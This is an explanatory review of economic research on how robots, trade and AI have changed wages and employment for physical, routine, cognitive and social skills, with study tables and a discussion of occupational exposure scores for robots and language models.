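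Roys and Taber tested three explanations. Changes in who did each job explained only part of the mismatch. Changes in taste explained very little. In the older generation, 49 per cent of men's moves between operator jobs and other work were into operator jobs, compared with 48 per cent in the younger generation. The difficulty of finding work fitted the record best. They estimate that the capital cost of an operator job doubled, so employers created fewer of them, but the men who still found one kept most of their pay. The fall in demand therefore reduced the number of jobs more than it reduced wages. Their model cannot reproduce the record without the difficulty of finding work, although they concede that mechanisms they did not try might also fit.

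Wage series can understate how much automation lowers the value of a skill. If robots eliminate half the jobs in a trade and the remaining workers earn the same, the measured return to their skill has not fallen, but the skill is worth much less to someone who cannot find a job that uses it.

*Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality* (Danieli, 2026) offers another explanation for the steady average, which is that technology can replace the skill a job needs without replacing the worker. Cashiers no longer do arithmetic, office administrators no longer memorise procedures, and production workers rarely need physical strength. Being good at the job then pays less. The most skilled workers lose the most and the least skilled may gain, so the average wage need not fall much.

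To test this, Danieli used a survey that followed American workers from 1980 to 2017 and estimated an equation of this form, leaving out a control for experience:

log wage = occupation term + (return to skill in that type of job and year) × worker's skill

In the equation, each worker has one fixed level of skill, estimated from their pay over the years. The return to that skill can differ between types of job and change over time. A few years of wages give only a noisy estimate of one person's skill, so Danieli used years of schooling to average out the noise across many people.

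In routine jobs (administrative, production and operator work), the return to skill fell by more than half between 1987 and 2017. If a clerk's greater skill brought 27 per cent more pay than a colleague's in 1987, the same difference in skill brought at most about 13 per cent more in 2017. The fall occurred almost entirely among people who stayed in routine jobs, so it is not simply the result of the best workers leaving.

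Many of the more skilled workers did stay out of routine jobs, though. The share of middle-skilled people entering work who took routine jobs fell from almost half in the early 1980s to about a third after 2010. By 2015 the average skill of routine workers had fallen below that of workers in sales, services and farming. Danieli calls these sales, service and farming jobs "manual", although they exclude factory work and include shop assistants. The return to skill in these jobs hardly changed, while in professional and managerial jobs it declined somewhat after the mid-1990s.

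Danieli's explanation also accounts for why middle wages in America fell behind both high and low wages in the 1990s. Danieli attributes about 79 per cent of the change from 1992 to 2002 to pay becoming more equal within low-paid occupations, mostly routine ones, and less equal within high-paid ones. Only 15 per cent came from a fall in the average pay of some occupations relative to others.

If robots affect work the way earlier routine technology did, they could reduce the extra pay for physical skill without eliminating many physical jobs or lowering average pay. For example, a lifting machine that lets anyone do the work of a strong warehouse worker would leave the jobs in place but end the extra pay for strength.

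Danieli's measure captures physical skill poorly, however. It ranks all workers on one scale, and the correction based on schooling gives most weight to abilities that go with education, so it would largely miss dexterity learned outside the classroom. This may be why Danieli finds the most skilled routine workers losing ground, while Roys and Taber estimate rising prices for relatively skilled men across occupations. Both results could hold if school-type ability lost value in factories and offices while manual ability gained value. Danieli also estimated a version that lets a worker's skill differ between types of job and found similar results, but that version does not separate physical from cognitive skill within a factory.

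### Social skill and the cost of dividing work

Economists have a reason to expect a rising return to social skill. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming 2017) models teams whose workers "trade tasks" so that each does what he or she is relatively good at. Trading takes effort because people have to explain, negotiate and check each other's work, and social skill reduces that effort.

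Suppose two colleagues each have to write a building proposal, which needs a drawing and a cost estimate. One takes two hours to do a drawing and six to do an estimate, while the other takes six and two. Working alone, each spends eight hours on a proposal. If one does both drawings and the other does both estimates, each spends four hours plus the time needed to coordinate. They save three hours each if coordination takes one hour each, but nothing if they misunderstand each other so often that it takes four. If both took four hours for each task, they would gain nothing by trading tasks, however well they got on. Social skill is therefore worth most where workers specialise in different things.

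Deming compared young Americans in the surveys that began in 1979 and 1997, and found a much greater return to social skill in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) uses the same two surveys to measure the returns to cognitive and social skill for men aged 23 to 33. It measures cognitive skill by their score on the test that the US armed forces use to screen recruits, and social skill by questions about how outgoing they were.

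| Extra pay for one standard deviation more | 1979 survey, working in 1982–1998 | 1997 survey, working in 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 15.4% | 8.6% |
| Sociability | 1.8% | 4.4% |

The return to social skill more than doubled, but it was still about half the return to test scores. Outgoing people were no more likely than others to work full-time in the older generation, but about 1.6 percentage points more likely in the younger one.

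Two questions about shyness are a limited measure of the ability to persuade, care for or lead people, and their wording differed between the surveys. Kim and Kwon built an alternative measure from identical questions, but the older participants answered those questions only in 2014, when they were around 50 or older. By then a career in sales or management might have made them more outgoing.

College graduates received most of the gain. Kim and Kwon found little increase in the return to social skill among men with only a high-school education, while graduates with strong social skills increasingly moved into jobs that use those skills and earned more as a result. Roys and Taber, whose model also draws on these surveys, found that the return for men without a degree rose from almost nothing to slightly less than the return to cognitive skill. The difference matters for workers leaving physical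 jobs, because if Kim and Kwon are right, a sociable warehouse worker without a degree gains little from the trend.

Deming measured social skills with one index, but a factor analysis by Benzell and colleagues produced two unrelated scales, leadership and cooperation. Leadership covers scheduling, staffing and directing subordinates, and cooperation covers concern for others, self-control and tolerance of stress. Psychiatrists score high on cooperation and low on leadership, while clergy score high on leadership and only moderately on cooperation.

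From 2006 to 2016, each point of leadership added 22 cents an hour to pay growth and about 4 per cent to employment growth. Each point of cooperation added about 7 per cent to employment growth but nothing measurable to pay. Leadership raised pay mostly in occupations with heavy computer use, whereas cooperation raised employment mostly where computers mattered less. Benzell and colleagues suggest that technology makes managers more valuable, while people whose main strength is cooperation turn to jobs that technology has changed less. More people looking for those jobs would explain why pay did not rise.

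European evidence supports the rise in returns to social skill but is less clear about general skill. *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts* (Navarini, 2023) compared Germans born between 1987 and 1995 with those born between 1996 and 2003. It estimated their cognitive, social and diligence skills from 156 measures, including test scores, school grades, personality and use of time. The return to social skill grew by 6.4 percentage points, mostly for people who also had high cognitive skill, while the return to cognitive skill did not change significantly. The return to diligence fell by about 10 percentage points among people with low cognitive skill, who tend to do routine work.

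Since the German data end in 2020, the younger group was at most 24 years old, and pay at that age is a poor guide to career earnings. Navarini's data also contain no measure of physical skill. A Swedish study by Edin and colleagues (2022), which Navarini cites, likewise found that the return to social skill rose, but it found that the return to cognitive skill fell.

Estimates for the years before 1990 disagree. Bacolod and Blum found no significant pay advantage for jobs with complex personal contact between 1968 and 1990, and the price of people skills was falling among graduates. They measured people skills with a single rating that scored mentoring and negotiating highest and taking instructions lowest, so it captured some leadership. But Roys and Taber estimate that the return to interpersonal skill was already rising in the 1980s among men who had not gone to college. The pay gap between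 the top and bottom thirds for interpersonal skill widened by about 5 percentage points in that decade.

### The lower return to test scores

The wage record for general skill is weaker than the forecast implies. The price of cognitive skill rose strongly until 1990, according to the occupational estimates, but the return to test scores was much lower for men working in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. An earlier comparison of the same two surveys by Castex and Dechter (2014) also found a decline and linked it to slower technological progress. Kim and Kwon found the decline at every level of education. Roys and Taber found that the cognitive gap fell after 1990, and Danieli found a lower return to skill in professional jobs, both of which are consistent with the decline.

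Teenagers who score well on tests are more likely to go to college, so part of the link between scores and pay comes through the degree. Kim and Kwon excluded that part by comparing men with the same education. Among these men, a test score one standard deviation higher went with 12.0 per cent higher pay in the older generation and 6.4 per cent in the younger one. Navarini adds that comparing people with the same degree can also bias the result, because someone who reached college despite a low score probably had other strengths, such as ambition, that raise pay. But the return to test scores fell by almost half with or without the adjustment for schooling, so the decline probably does not come from the choice of method.

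The relative value of physical skill may therefore have risen for some groups even without any rise in pay for physical skill. Among the least educated men, cognitive skill lost value while manual skill kept or gained value. Among all workers over a longer period, the shift from motor-intensive to cognitive jobs in the 1970s and 1980s was much larger. Which comparison is relevant to the forecast depends on whether the worker could have become a graduate.

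### Graduates, trade, unions and minimum wages

The college wage premium, how much more graduates earn than people who finished only high school, is the most common measure of the return to general skill. It began to rise in the late 1970s, almost a decade after pay for cognitive skill did in Bacolod and Blum's estimates, and kept rising for decades while the number of graduates grew. More graduates would normally lower their pay, so economists infer that employers' demand for them grew faster than the supply.

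The college premium can rise while the return to test scores falls, if employers pay more for a degree but less for differences in ability among people with the same degree. The premium also depends on who goes to college. Roys and Taber estimate that as more young men went, those who did not had lower cognitive skill than before and slightly higher manual skill. Part of the growing gap between the groups would therefore have appeared even if employers had not changed what they paid for any skill. The supply of graduates also affects physical workers directly, because when more people go to college, fewer compete for manual work.

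Trade may also have lowered pay for physical skills, since moving a factory abroad removes routine physical work much as a robot does. Charles and colleagues (2019), whose study Roys and Taber discuss, attribute a large part of the fall in pay among less educated men to the decline of manufacturing. Pay in other sectors fell by similar amounts, because former factory workers and their neighbours competed for the same jobs. Until 2007, a housing boom hid some of the damage to employment, presumably by giving these men building work. Roys and Taber's model measures falls in demand for an occupation but does not identify their cause, so it cannot separate the effects of automation from those of trade.

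Danieli argues that unions and minimum wages explain little of the change in American pay during the 1990s. A higher minimum wage or weaker unions should mainly change pay by industry or education group, but pay changed mainly by occupation, especially in routine jobs. Grouping workers by industry or education left much more of the trend unexplained than grouping them by occupation. This is good evidence that something specific to routine jobs was happening, but weaker evidence against the minimum wage as a cause, because cashiers contributed most to the result. Their pay is close to the minimum and would also become more equal if the minimum rose. Danieli replies that a higher minimum wage should then have had a similar effect on service jobs, where the change was smaller.

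Routine employment also shrank in rich countries outside the United States, but most of them did not have the same swings in inequality among lower-paid workers. Danieli suggests that stronger institutions in those countries, such as higher minimum wages, may have limited technology's effect on pay. If so, the same machine could lower the return to a physical skill in one country and reduce the number of jobs without lowering wages in another.

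## Studies of robot adoption: what happened to manual workers' pay

Robots arrived in the same decades as computers, increased imports and changes in schooling, so economists cannot isolate their effect on pay from wage records alone. Instead, they compare regions, industries, firms or workers that received many robots with similar ones that received few. Nearly all of this research concerns industrial robots, which the International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that counts them, defines as automatically controlled, reprogrammable machines with several uses. They weld, paint, assemble, pack and move materials. The definition excludes cranes, which need an operator, and looms, which can do only one job.

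### Places with more robots and places with fewer

The best-known study is by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, who compared 722 American commuting zones (areas within which people both live and work) between 1990 and 2007. The federation counts robots by industry, not by town, so they estimated each zone's exposure from the industries it had before the robots came:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's workers × robots the industry added per thousand workers)

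Suppose 10 per cent of workers in a car town make cars, compared with 1 per cent in a college town. If carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, exposure is 2 in the car town and 0.2 in the college town. (The published measure also adjusts for each industry's growth.)

Comparing the two towns directly could mislead, because an American carmaker in trouble might cut pay and buy robots in the same year, and a researcher would then wrongly blame the robots for the pay cut. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American adoption from what the same industries did in five European countries that were ahead in robotics, since trouble at an American plant did not cause European factories to automate. The method fails if something else, such as competition from China, affected the same industry on both continents. To address this, they controlled for Chinese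 imports and found that the zones with high exposure had followed ordinary trends in pay and employment from 1970 to 1990. The car industry remains a weak point because its employment accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure between zones, but the estimates for car-industry robots and for all other robots were similar.

One more robot per thousand workers, roughly the whole American increase over the period, lowered a zone's hourly pay by 0.77 per cent and the share of its people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points, relative to a zone with no exposure. By this estimate, the car town's pay would fall about 1.4 per cent behind the college town's. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared pay within groups of the same age, sex, education and race, which removes only part of the composition effect.

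The national effect is smaller, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots lowered pay by 0.42 per cent and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs. These figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model that assumes, for example, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30 per cent. Either way, the change is modest. Chinese imports eliminated about two and a half times as many jobs in exposed areas. For someone earning $25 an hour, a 0.42 per cent fall in pay is about 10 cents an hour.

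The job losses fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. Pay fell most clearly in the bottom third of the distribution, though among people without a college degree it also fell for those well above the middle. No education group gained, not even people with master's degrees or doctorates. So in these areas, robots widened the gap between low and high pay without raising what employers paid for reasoning.

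Many of the lost jobs were ones that robots could not do. Construction, shops and personal services also shrank in exposed zones, because factory workers with less income spend less on things like house extensions and haircuts. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this indirect loss accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in local demand for labour. A bricklayer in the car town could therefore lose work even though bricklaying had become no easier to automate.

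### Industries and countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, found more favourable effects across 17 countries over the same years. They compared industries and, to isolate the effect of robots, used the tasks that each industry's workers did before robots were common. An industry with many welders and painters, for example, had more reason to buy robots than one with many drivers. Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of employment did fall. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that robots raised wages.

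The composition effect may explain part of the difference between the two studies, although they also cover different countries. If a robot displaces a fairly low-paid welder, the car industry's average wage rises, whereas the local comparison includes the welder's new wage if he stays in the area.

Germany had far more robots than America, and its factory workers kept their jobs more often. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used administrative records on local labour markets and individual workers, and found that robots removed manufacturing jobs but new service jobs fully made up for them. In an earlier version, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), which covers 1994 to 2014, the new jobs were in business services. Workers already in exposed factories had more stable employment than others, largely because they took over new tasks in the same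 plant.

The losses fell mostly on young people, who found fewer factory openings. The new tasks also made for better jobs by several measures, and young Germans moved from vocational training towards colleges and universities, according to the University of Konstanz's *Arbeitsmärkte in Zeiten von Robotertechnik*, a summary of the study. If fewer people train for a trade each year, trained workers become scarcer, and their pay could hold up long after demand for new recruits has dropped. A survey of current workers' wages would miss the young people who never entered the trade.

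### Following firms and workers

These studies had no records of which firms bought robots. When economists obtained such records, the findings at first seemed to reverse. In France, Spain, Canada and Denmark, firms that bought robots grew faster and usually employed more people than firms that did not.

Suppose two rival factories employ 1,000 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 1,040 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 940. A researcher who compared the two factories would conclude that robots create jobs, yet the industry has lost 20 jobs. Job growth at firms that buy robots is therefore compatible with the local job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found.

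Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed individual people. They linked Dutch tax records to import records and labour force surveys for 2009 to 2020, covering 333,000 people who had worked in industry, which here includes construction, energy and transport. They counted a firm as a robot adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. This threshold excludes installation and programming, which can cost tens of thousands of euros. Only 218 of 46,914 firms qualified, but they were large and employed 6.8 per cent of the workers.

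After adopting robots, firms raised output by about 15 per cent and hours worked by 4 per cent, compared with similar firms. The share of their income that went to workers fell by about 5 percentage points.

To find out which workers gained, Acemoglu and colleagues split staff into those whose tasks robots could do and everyone else. They made the split in three ways, based on whether the worker did routine blue-collar work, whether their job title named a task robots do (such as welding or painting), and whether they had left education at secondary level. The table gives the percentage change in hourly pay after the firm adopted robots.

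| Exposed group | Exposed workers, all staff compared | Exposed workers, same person followed | Other workers, all staff compared | Other workers, same person followed | Exposed workers' loss relative to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blue-collar | −5.4 | −0.8 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Job title names a robot task | −6.1 | −1.4 | +3.2 | +1.4 | −2.6 |
| Secondary schooling at most | −6.9 | −1.3 | +4.9 | +1.8 | −3.4 |

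The 5.4 per cent loss overstates what happened to a typical routine worker. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each person's pay with their own earlier pay, the loss fell to 0.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The losses for the other two exposed groups are borderline significant. Acemoglu and colleagues say the estimates shrank by about half, which is fair for the workers who gained, but the loss for routine blue-collar workers shrank by about 85 per cent.

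They looked for the reason and found that firms that would later buy robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots could not do, and that their pay was growing faster anyway. They found little sign that robots changed who worked at a firm.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to the relative value of skills. It compares people inside the same firm in the same year, so a good or bad year for the firm cannot distort it. Routine blue-collar workers' pay fell 2.3 per cent behind that of colleagues in other kinds of work, or 46 cents an hour for someone on €20. The gap is clearly different from zero, and it arose mostly because the colleagues' pay rose.

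Individual routine workers also lost about 2.7 per cent of their hours, compared with 1.5 per cent for other staff. Firms' total hours still rose because they hired more people. Existing routine workers became about 1.2 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to have a job at all. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, so the same robots might have led to more job losses in a country with looser rules. Total personal income, which combines pay, hours and employment, fell by about 1.5 per cent for exposed workers and rose by about 1.5 per cent for the others. Women and workers aged 55 or over did worse than the rest.

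Robot adoption also affected workers at rival firms. Acemoglu and colleagues measured the share of each industry's sales that went to firms with robots, and used earlier adoption in South Korea and Taiwan to estimate the causal effect. In firms without robots, a rise of one standard deviation in this share reduced hours by 6 per cent. It raised the pay of workers in non-routine jobs by about 3 per cent, presumably because firms with robots were competing to hire them. It lowered the incomes of routine workers, such as machine operators, by about 4.6 per cent relative to those of their colleagues.

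None of these are long-run effects. Pay began to change in the year before installation, when firms were presumably reorganising, and the main estimates of when pay changed stop a year after installation. In the American data, extending the period to 2014 made the local pay loss about 40 per cent larger and the employment loss about 40 per cent smaller, which suggests that wages adjust slowly.

### Physical skill or routine work?

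Robots hurt people who did routine manual work, but the Dutch evidence cannot show whether other physical work was safe. Its "other workers" include the electrician who repairs the conveyor as well as the engineer, the accountant and the sales manager, so their average gain of about 1.5 per cent could hide a large gain for the engineer and none for the electrician. The exposed group is also partly defined by the outcome, because an occupation enters the job-title measure when robots already do something named in its title. The harm to these workers is therefore only weak evidence about which jobs robots might enter next.

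Routine work can also be skilled. Welding and machining take training, and welders and machinists were among the workers who lost most in the American study. Industrial robots replaced some skilled workers along with many unskilled ones when the work was the same each time.

The people who install, program and maintain robots are the most obvious candidates to gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite estimates that about two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to the local specialists who do this, so each robot brings a good deal of work that combines manual and technical skill. Yet they found no occupation whose employment grew in exposed zones. The specialists may live elsewhere, or there may be too few of them to affect the results. The German factory workers who moved to new tasks in the same plant are better evidence that people can do well alongside robots. But none of these studies estimates robot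 technicians' pay separately, so we still don't know how much of the gain from robots goes to skilled manual workers.

### Two centuries of machines

To see whether the pattern is specific to robots, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used patents going back to the nineteenth century as a record of new technology. Since no official list of tasks exists before 1939, they had a language model with web search write one for each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. They measured how closely the wording of each task matched that of new patents, and counted a task as exposed to a patent if the match was among the closest 5 per cent.

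An automatic telephone exchange, for example, matched the tasks of telephone operators. The descriptions a model wrote for 1910 could easily contain errors, but those it wrote for 1940, 1980 and 2010 resembled the official ones.

Occupations one standard deviation more exposed grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade. The effect was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend their time on their other tasks. This agrees with the bundle-of-tasks models. The results are weak for 1880 to 1920, when census definitions of occupations were changing, so Liu and colleagues rely on the period after 1910.

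They also split tasks by type:

| Type of task that new technology matched | Link with later employment, 1910–1950 | Link with later employment, 1960–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Negative | Negative |
| Cognitive | Positive | Negative |
| Interpersonal | None | None |

Technology replaced manual work throughout the twentieth century. It helped people who worked with information until computers arrived, then began to replace some of them too. Interpersonal tasks seldom matched new patents in any period, which fits Deming's finding that social skills gained value.

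This is the strongest long-run support for the forecast about physical skill, but two further results qualify it. When Liu and colleagues compared occupations that began with the same share of manual tasks, those that new patents matched more closely still grew more slowly, although the difference was somewhat smaller and less precisely estimated. The losses therefore depended on whether someone had invented a machine for that particular work, as well as on how manual the work was.

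Second, production, transport and construction jobs together shrank by 1.7 per cent a year relative to low-skilled services between 1910 and 2020, and technology accounts for about half of that decline. Low-skilled services include much physical work, such as cleaning, so much of the physical work that machines replaced in factories and on building sites had a counterpart in services that kept growing.

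Liu and colleagues measure employment, not pay, and in Autor and Thompson's model the two can move in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues do report wages for one historical case, the craft of making window glass. The glass was once blown by hand, and skilled blowers and gatherers were in a strong position until a machine that drew glass in large cylinders replaced them within a generation. Their wages fell by 40 per cent, and several skilled trades disappeared.

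### Programmed machines in factories

Industrial robots have mostly taken on tasks that engineers could specify in advance, such as welding the same seam on each car body, so the losses fell on routine workers. A robot that learns its movements from examples or practice would not need every step specified, and could in principle do repair, cleaning or care work. The estimated gains of "other workers" in the Netherlands would then not predict what happens to plumbers, because plumbers would be exposed too.

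The small scale of past adoption is another reason for caution. America had 255 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2020, up from 35 in 1993, and most workplaces still had none. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that pay and employment may respond differently once robots are widespread. Displaced assemblers could look for work in warehouses, building sites and kitchens while those places had few robots. If robots enter all of them at the same time, displaced workers will have fewer physical jobs to move into.

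## Scores of which jobs software AI and robots could reach

Economists use *exposure* scores to estimate which jobs a robot that learns could enter, because records of past robots cannot show this. The scores rate how far a technology could do, or help with, the tasks of each occupation. They exist for both robots and software AI and cover hundreds of occupations, including many that no robot has entered. They give the clearest picture of which work each technology could reach, but predicting pay from them takes several more steps.

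### How to build a robot score

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, built a score by matching what robots might do with the abilities jobs require. They used a language model to extract robot capabilities from 78 research, industry and standards documents, and condensed these into 16, such as grasping, moving over terrain and planning a path. They paired each of the 16 with each of O*NET's 52 abilities, making 832 pairs.

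A second language model rated how closely each pair was related, from 0 to 4. It rated each pair 20 times, five times each in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. Sartor and colleagues averaged the ratings, divided by four to get a number between 0 and 1, and added up the 16 numbers for each ability. The total is 7.00 for manual dexterity and 1.54 for oral expression.

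An occupation's score is a weighted average of these totals:

score = sum of (ability total × weight) ÷ sum of weights

weight = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

O*NET rates each ability by importance and level (that is, complexity). Suppose a fitter's job needs only two abilities. Manual dexterity has importance 4 and level 3.5, so its weight is (4 ÷ 5) × (3.5 ÷ 7) = 0.4. Oral expression has importance 2 and level 3.5, so its weight is 0.2. Manual dexterity scores 7.00 and oral expression 1.54, so the fitter's score is the weighted average, (7.00 × 0.4 + 1.54 × 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or 5.18. A tour guide with the two sets of ratings swapped would score 3.36.

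Finally, Sartor and colleagues rescaled the scores of all 774 occupations to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The rescaled scores range from −2.38 to 2.11.

The totals for single abilities are sometimes odd. Spatial orientation has the highest (11.75), which is partly why airline pilots rank 14th of the 774 occupations. Deductive reasoning (5.75) is above finger dexterity (4.51), static strength (3.51) and stamina (2.08). This is probably because the model was asked whether using a robot capability engages the human ability. A machine that never tires hardly engages stamina in this sense, although it would make workers' stamina much less scarce. The index is therefore a poor guide to whether robots would lower the price of strength before that of craft.

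The ranking of occupations depends little on the exact ratings. A different language model gave nearly the same occupational scores, with a correlation of 0.98. Sartor and colleagues also replaced all the ratings with a crude rule that gave 1 to the 19 abilities that involve moving the body and 0 to the rest. The resulting ranking still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, so the score largely measures how physical a job is.

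### Robots and software AI at opposite ends

Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and hand sewers have the highest robot scores, and university teachers of foreign languages have the lowest. Better-paid occupations tend to be less exposed (a correlation of −0.42), as do those that require more education (−0.71).

Sartor and colleagues compared their results with a score for language models by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who also started from O*NET's abilities. Across 22 job families, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.93. The table shows ten of the families. Zero is the average occupation on each measure.

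| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to software AI |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
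| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |

Construction is the job family most exposed to robots and least exposed to software AI. Few kinds of work are far above average on both measures, so the two technologies would mostly affect different people. The scores don't cover timing, so they can't show which effect would come first or by how long.

Healthcare support and personal care are the only two of the 22 job families that score at or below average on both measures. This seems to support the forecast that social skills will gain value, but the method can hardly test that forecast because it scores jobs only on abilities. The 52 abilities include speaking and listening, but O*NET lists persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness as skills, so the scores leave out most of what a care worker does for people.

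### Patents and task ratings

Other researchers start from a job's tasks. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) measured how much the wording of patents overlaps with the wording of job descriptions, much as Liu and colleagues did for two centuries of technology. Using this method, Webb found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations most exposed to software and industrial robots, then used those relationships to predict the effects of AI.

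This link to past wages is unusual among exposure scores. It helps only if AI affects the jobs it reaches as earlier machines did. The theory gives reasons to doubt that, because the effect depends on whether a machine takes over the easy or the expert part of a job. Webb's robot ranking has a correlation of 0.79 with that of Sartor and colleagues, so jobs that resemble old robot patents also tend to match the abilities of future robots.

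*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) provides the most widely used score of jobs' exposure to language models. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. In the version most researchers use, a task counts as 1 if the model could do this without additional software, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which two count as 1, four as 0.5 and four as 0, would score 0.4. About 80 per cent of American workers are in jobs that score at least 0.1, and 19 per cent are in jobs that score at least 0.5.

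These scores depend on which AI model assigns them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure with three newer models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work, which probably include many skilled trades. The scores are most stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work, where exposure was already fairly clear.

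Some scores also exclude physical work by design. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated how easily AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. They gave zero to the 40.7 per cent of tasks that require a body. Construction averages 8 on their 100-point scale and office support 49. Construction scores low because they studied only software, so its score is not evidence that builders' work is hard for machines to learn.

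Their results show that not all blue-collar work is physical in this sense. Railroad conductors and operators of gas and chemical plants score much higher here than on Eloundou's measure, because much of their work is monitoring and control. An operator who watches gauges could lose work to software even without robots.

### Moravec's paradox

All of these scores reflect the state of machines at a particular time. Schaal looked for something more lasting in *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could more easily match adults at draughts than one-year-olds at seeing and moving about. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline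 each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

One explanation is that natural selection has improved seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so nearly everyone does them well and they feel effortless. People have done mathematics for a much shorter time and differ greatly in their ability at it. If so, large differences between people would be a sign that a task is easy to automate.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this into a score. Three language models rated some 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

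- how much people differ in their performance of the task
- how much digital data exists to train a model on it
- how much it depends on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot easily put into words
- how far the human brain has a built-in advantage over artificial neural networks

Schaal averaged the four ratings equally and gave an occupation's core tasks double weight. Management, science and technical jobs scored as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as least exposed. Riggers, who set up lifting gear, and power-line installers have some of the lowest scores, so the ranking puts skilled manual trades among the safest jobs.

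Schaal's score has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's measure. Schaal takes this as support for both, since the instructions to the models were quite different. But language models produced both sets of ratings, which may rest on the same assumptions about which jobs AI can do. Schaal's own models also differed in their ratings, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81, and one of them successfully rated only about 60 per cent of the tasks.

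*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the AI as Normal Technology site, disputes the paradox, objecting that nobody has tested it empirically. The essay argues that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on and does not predict which will be easy or hard. It adds that many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and that researchers have little reason to discuss them. This objection weakens Schaal's claim to have found a lasting ranking. If robots have lagged partly because they attracted less money, data and attention, they could catch up faster than the evolutionary explanation implies.

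### A ranking that flipped within a decade

The record of past scores is another reason for caution. In 2013 Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for the rest. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, compared these probabilities with newer scores. To do so, they had language models break 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small steps and grouped the steps by their wording. A plumber's call-out, for example, includes taking the address, reassuring the customer, finding the leak, cutting the pipe and sending the invoice.

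The kinds of work at the two ends of the scale changed places:

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Analysing data | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The middle of the ranking did not reverse in the same way. Across all occupations, the old and new scores are almost unrelated.

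The ends of the scale swapped partly because Frey and Osborne included mobile robots, whereas the newer scores mostly concern language models. Gao and Huang accept this, but argue that the choice of what to include reflects what people at the time expect machines to do next. They cite Georgieff and Milanez, who found that employment in the occupations Frey and Osborne had rated most at risk grew over the following decade, though more slowly than in other occupations. A young person who avoided the trades in 2013 because of the ranking would have moved towards the work that now scores highest. If robots improve as language models did, the ranking could reverse again.

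### What workers use AI for, and whether its work is good enough

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that an Eloundou score does not record whether workers complete tasks with AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job.

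AI use is generally higher in desk jobs than in manual jobs. About 81 per cent of computer programmers used AI, compared with 14 per cent of janitors and 10 per cent of painters. None of the surveyed workers who drove trucks to work sites or inspected electrical systems for defects used AI for those tasks.

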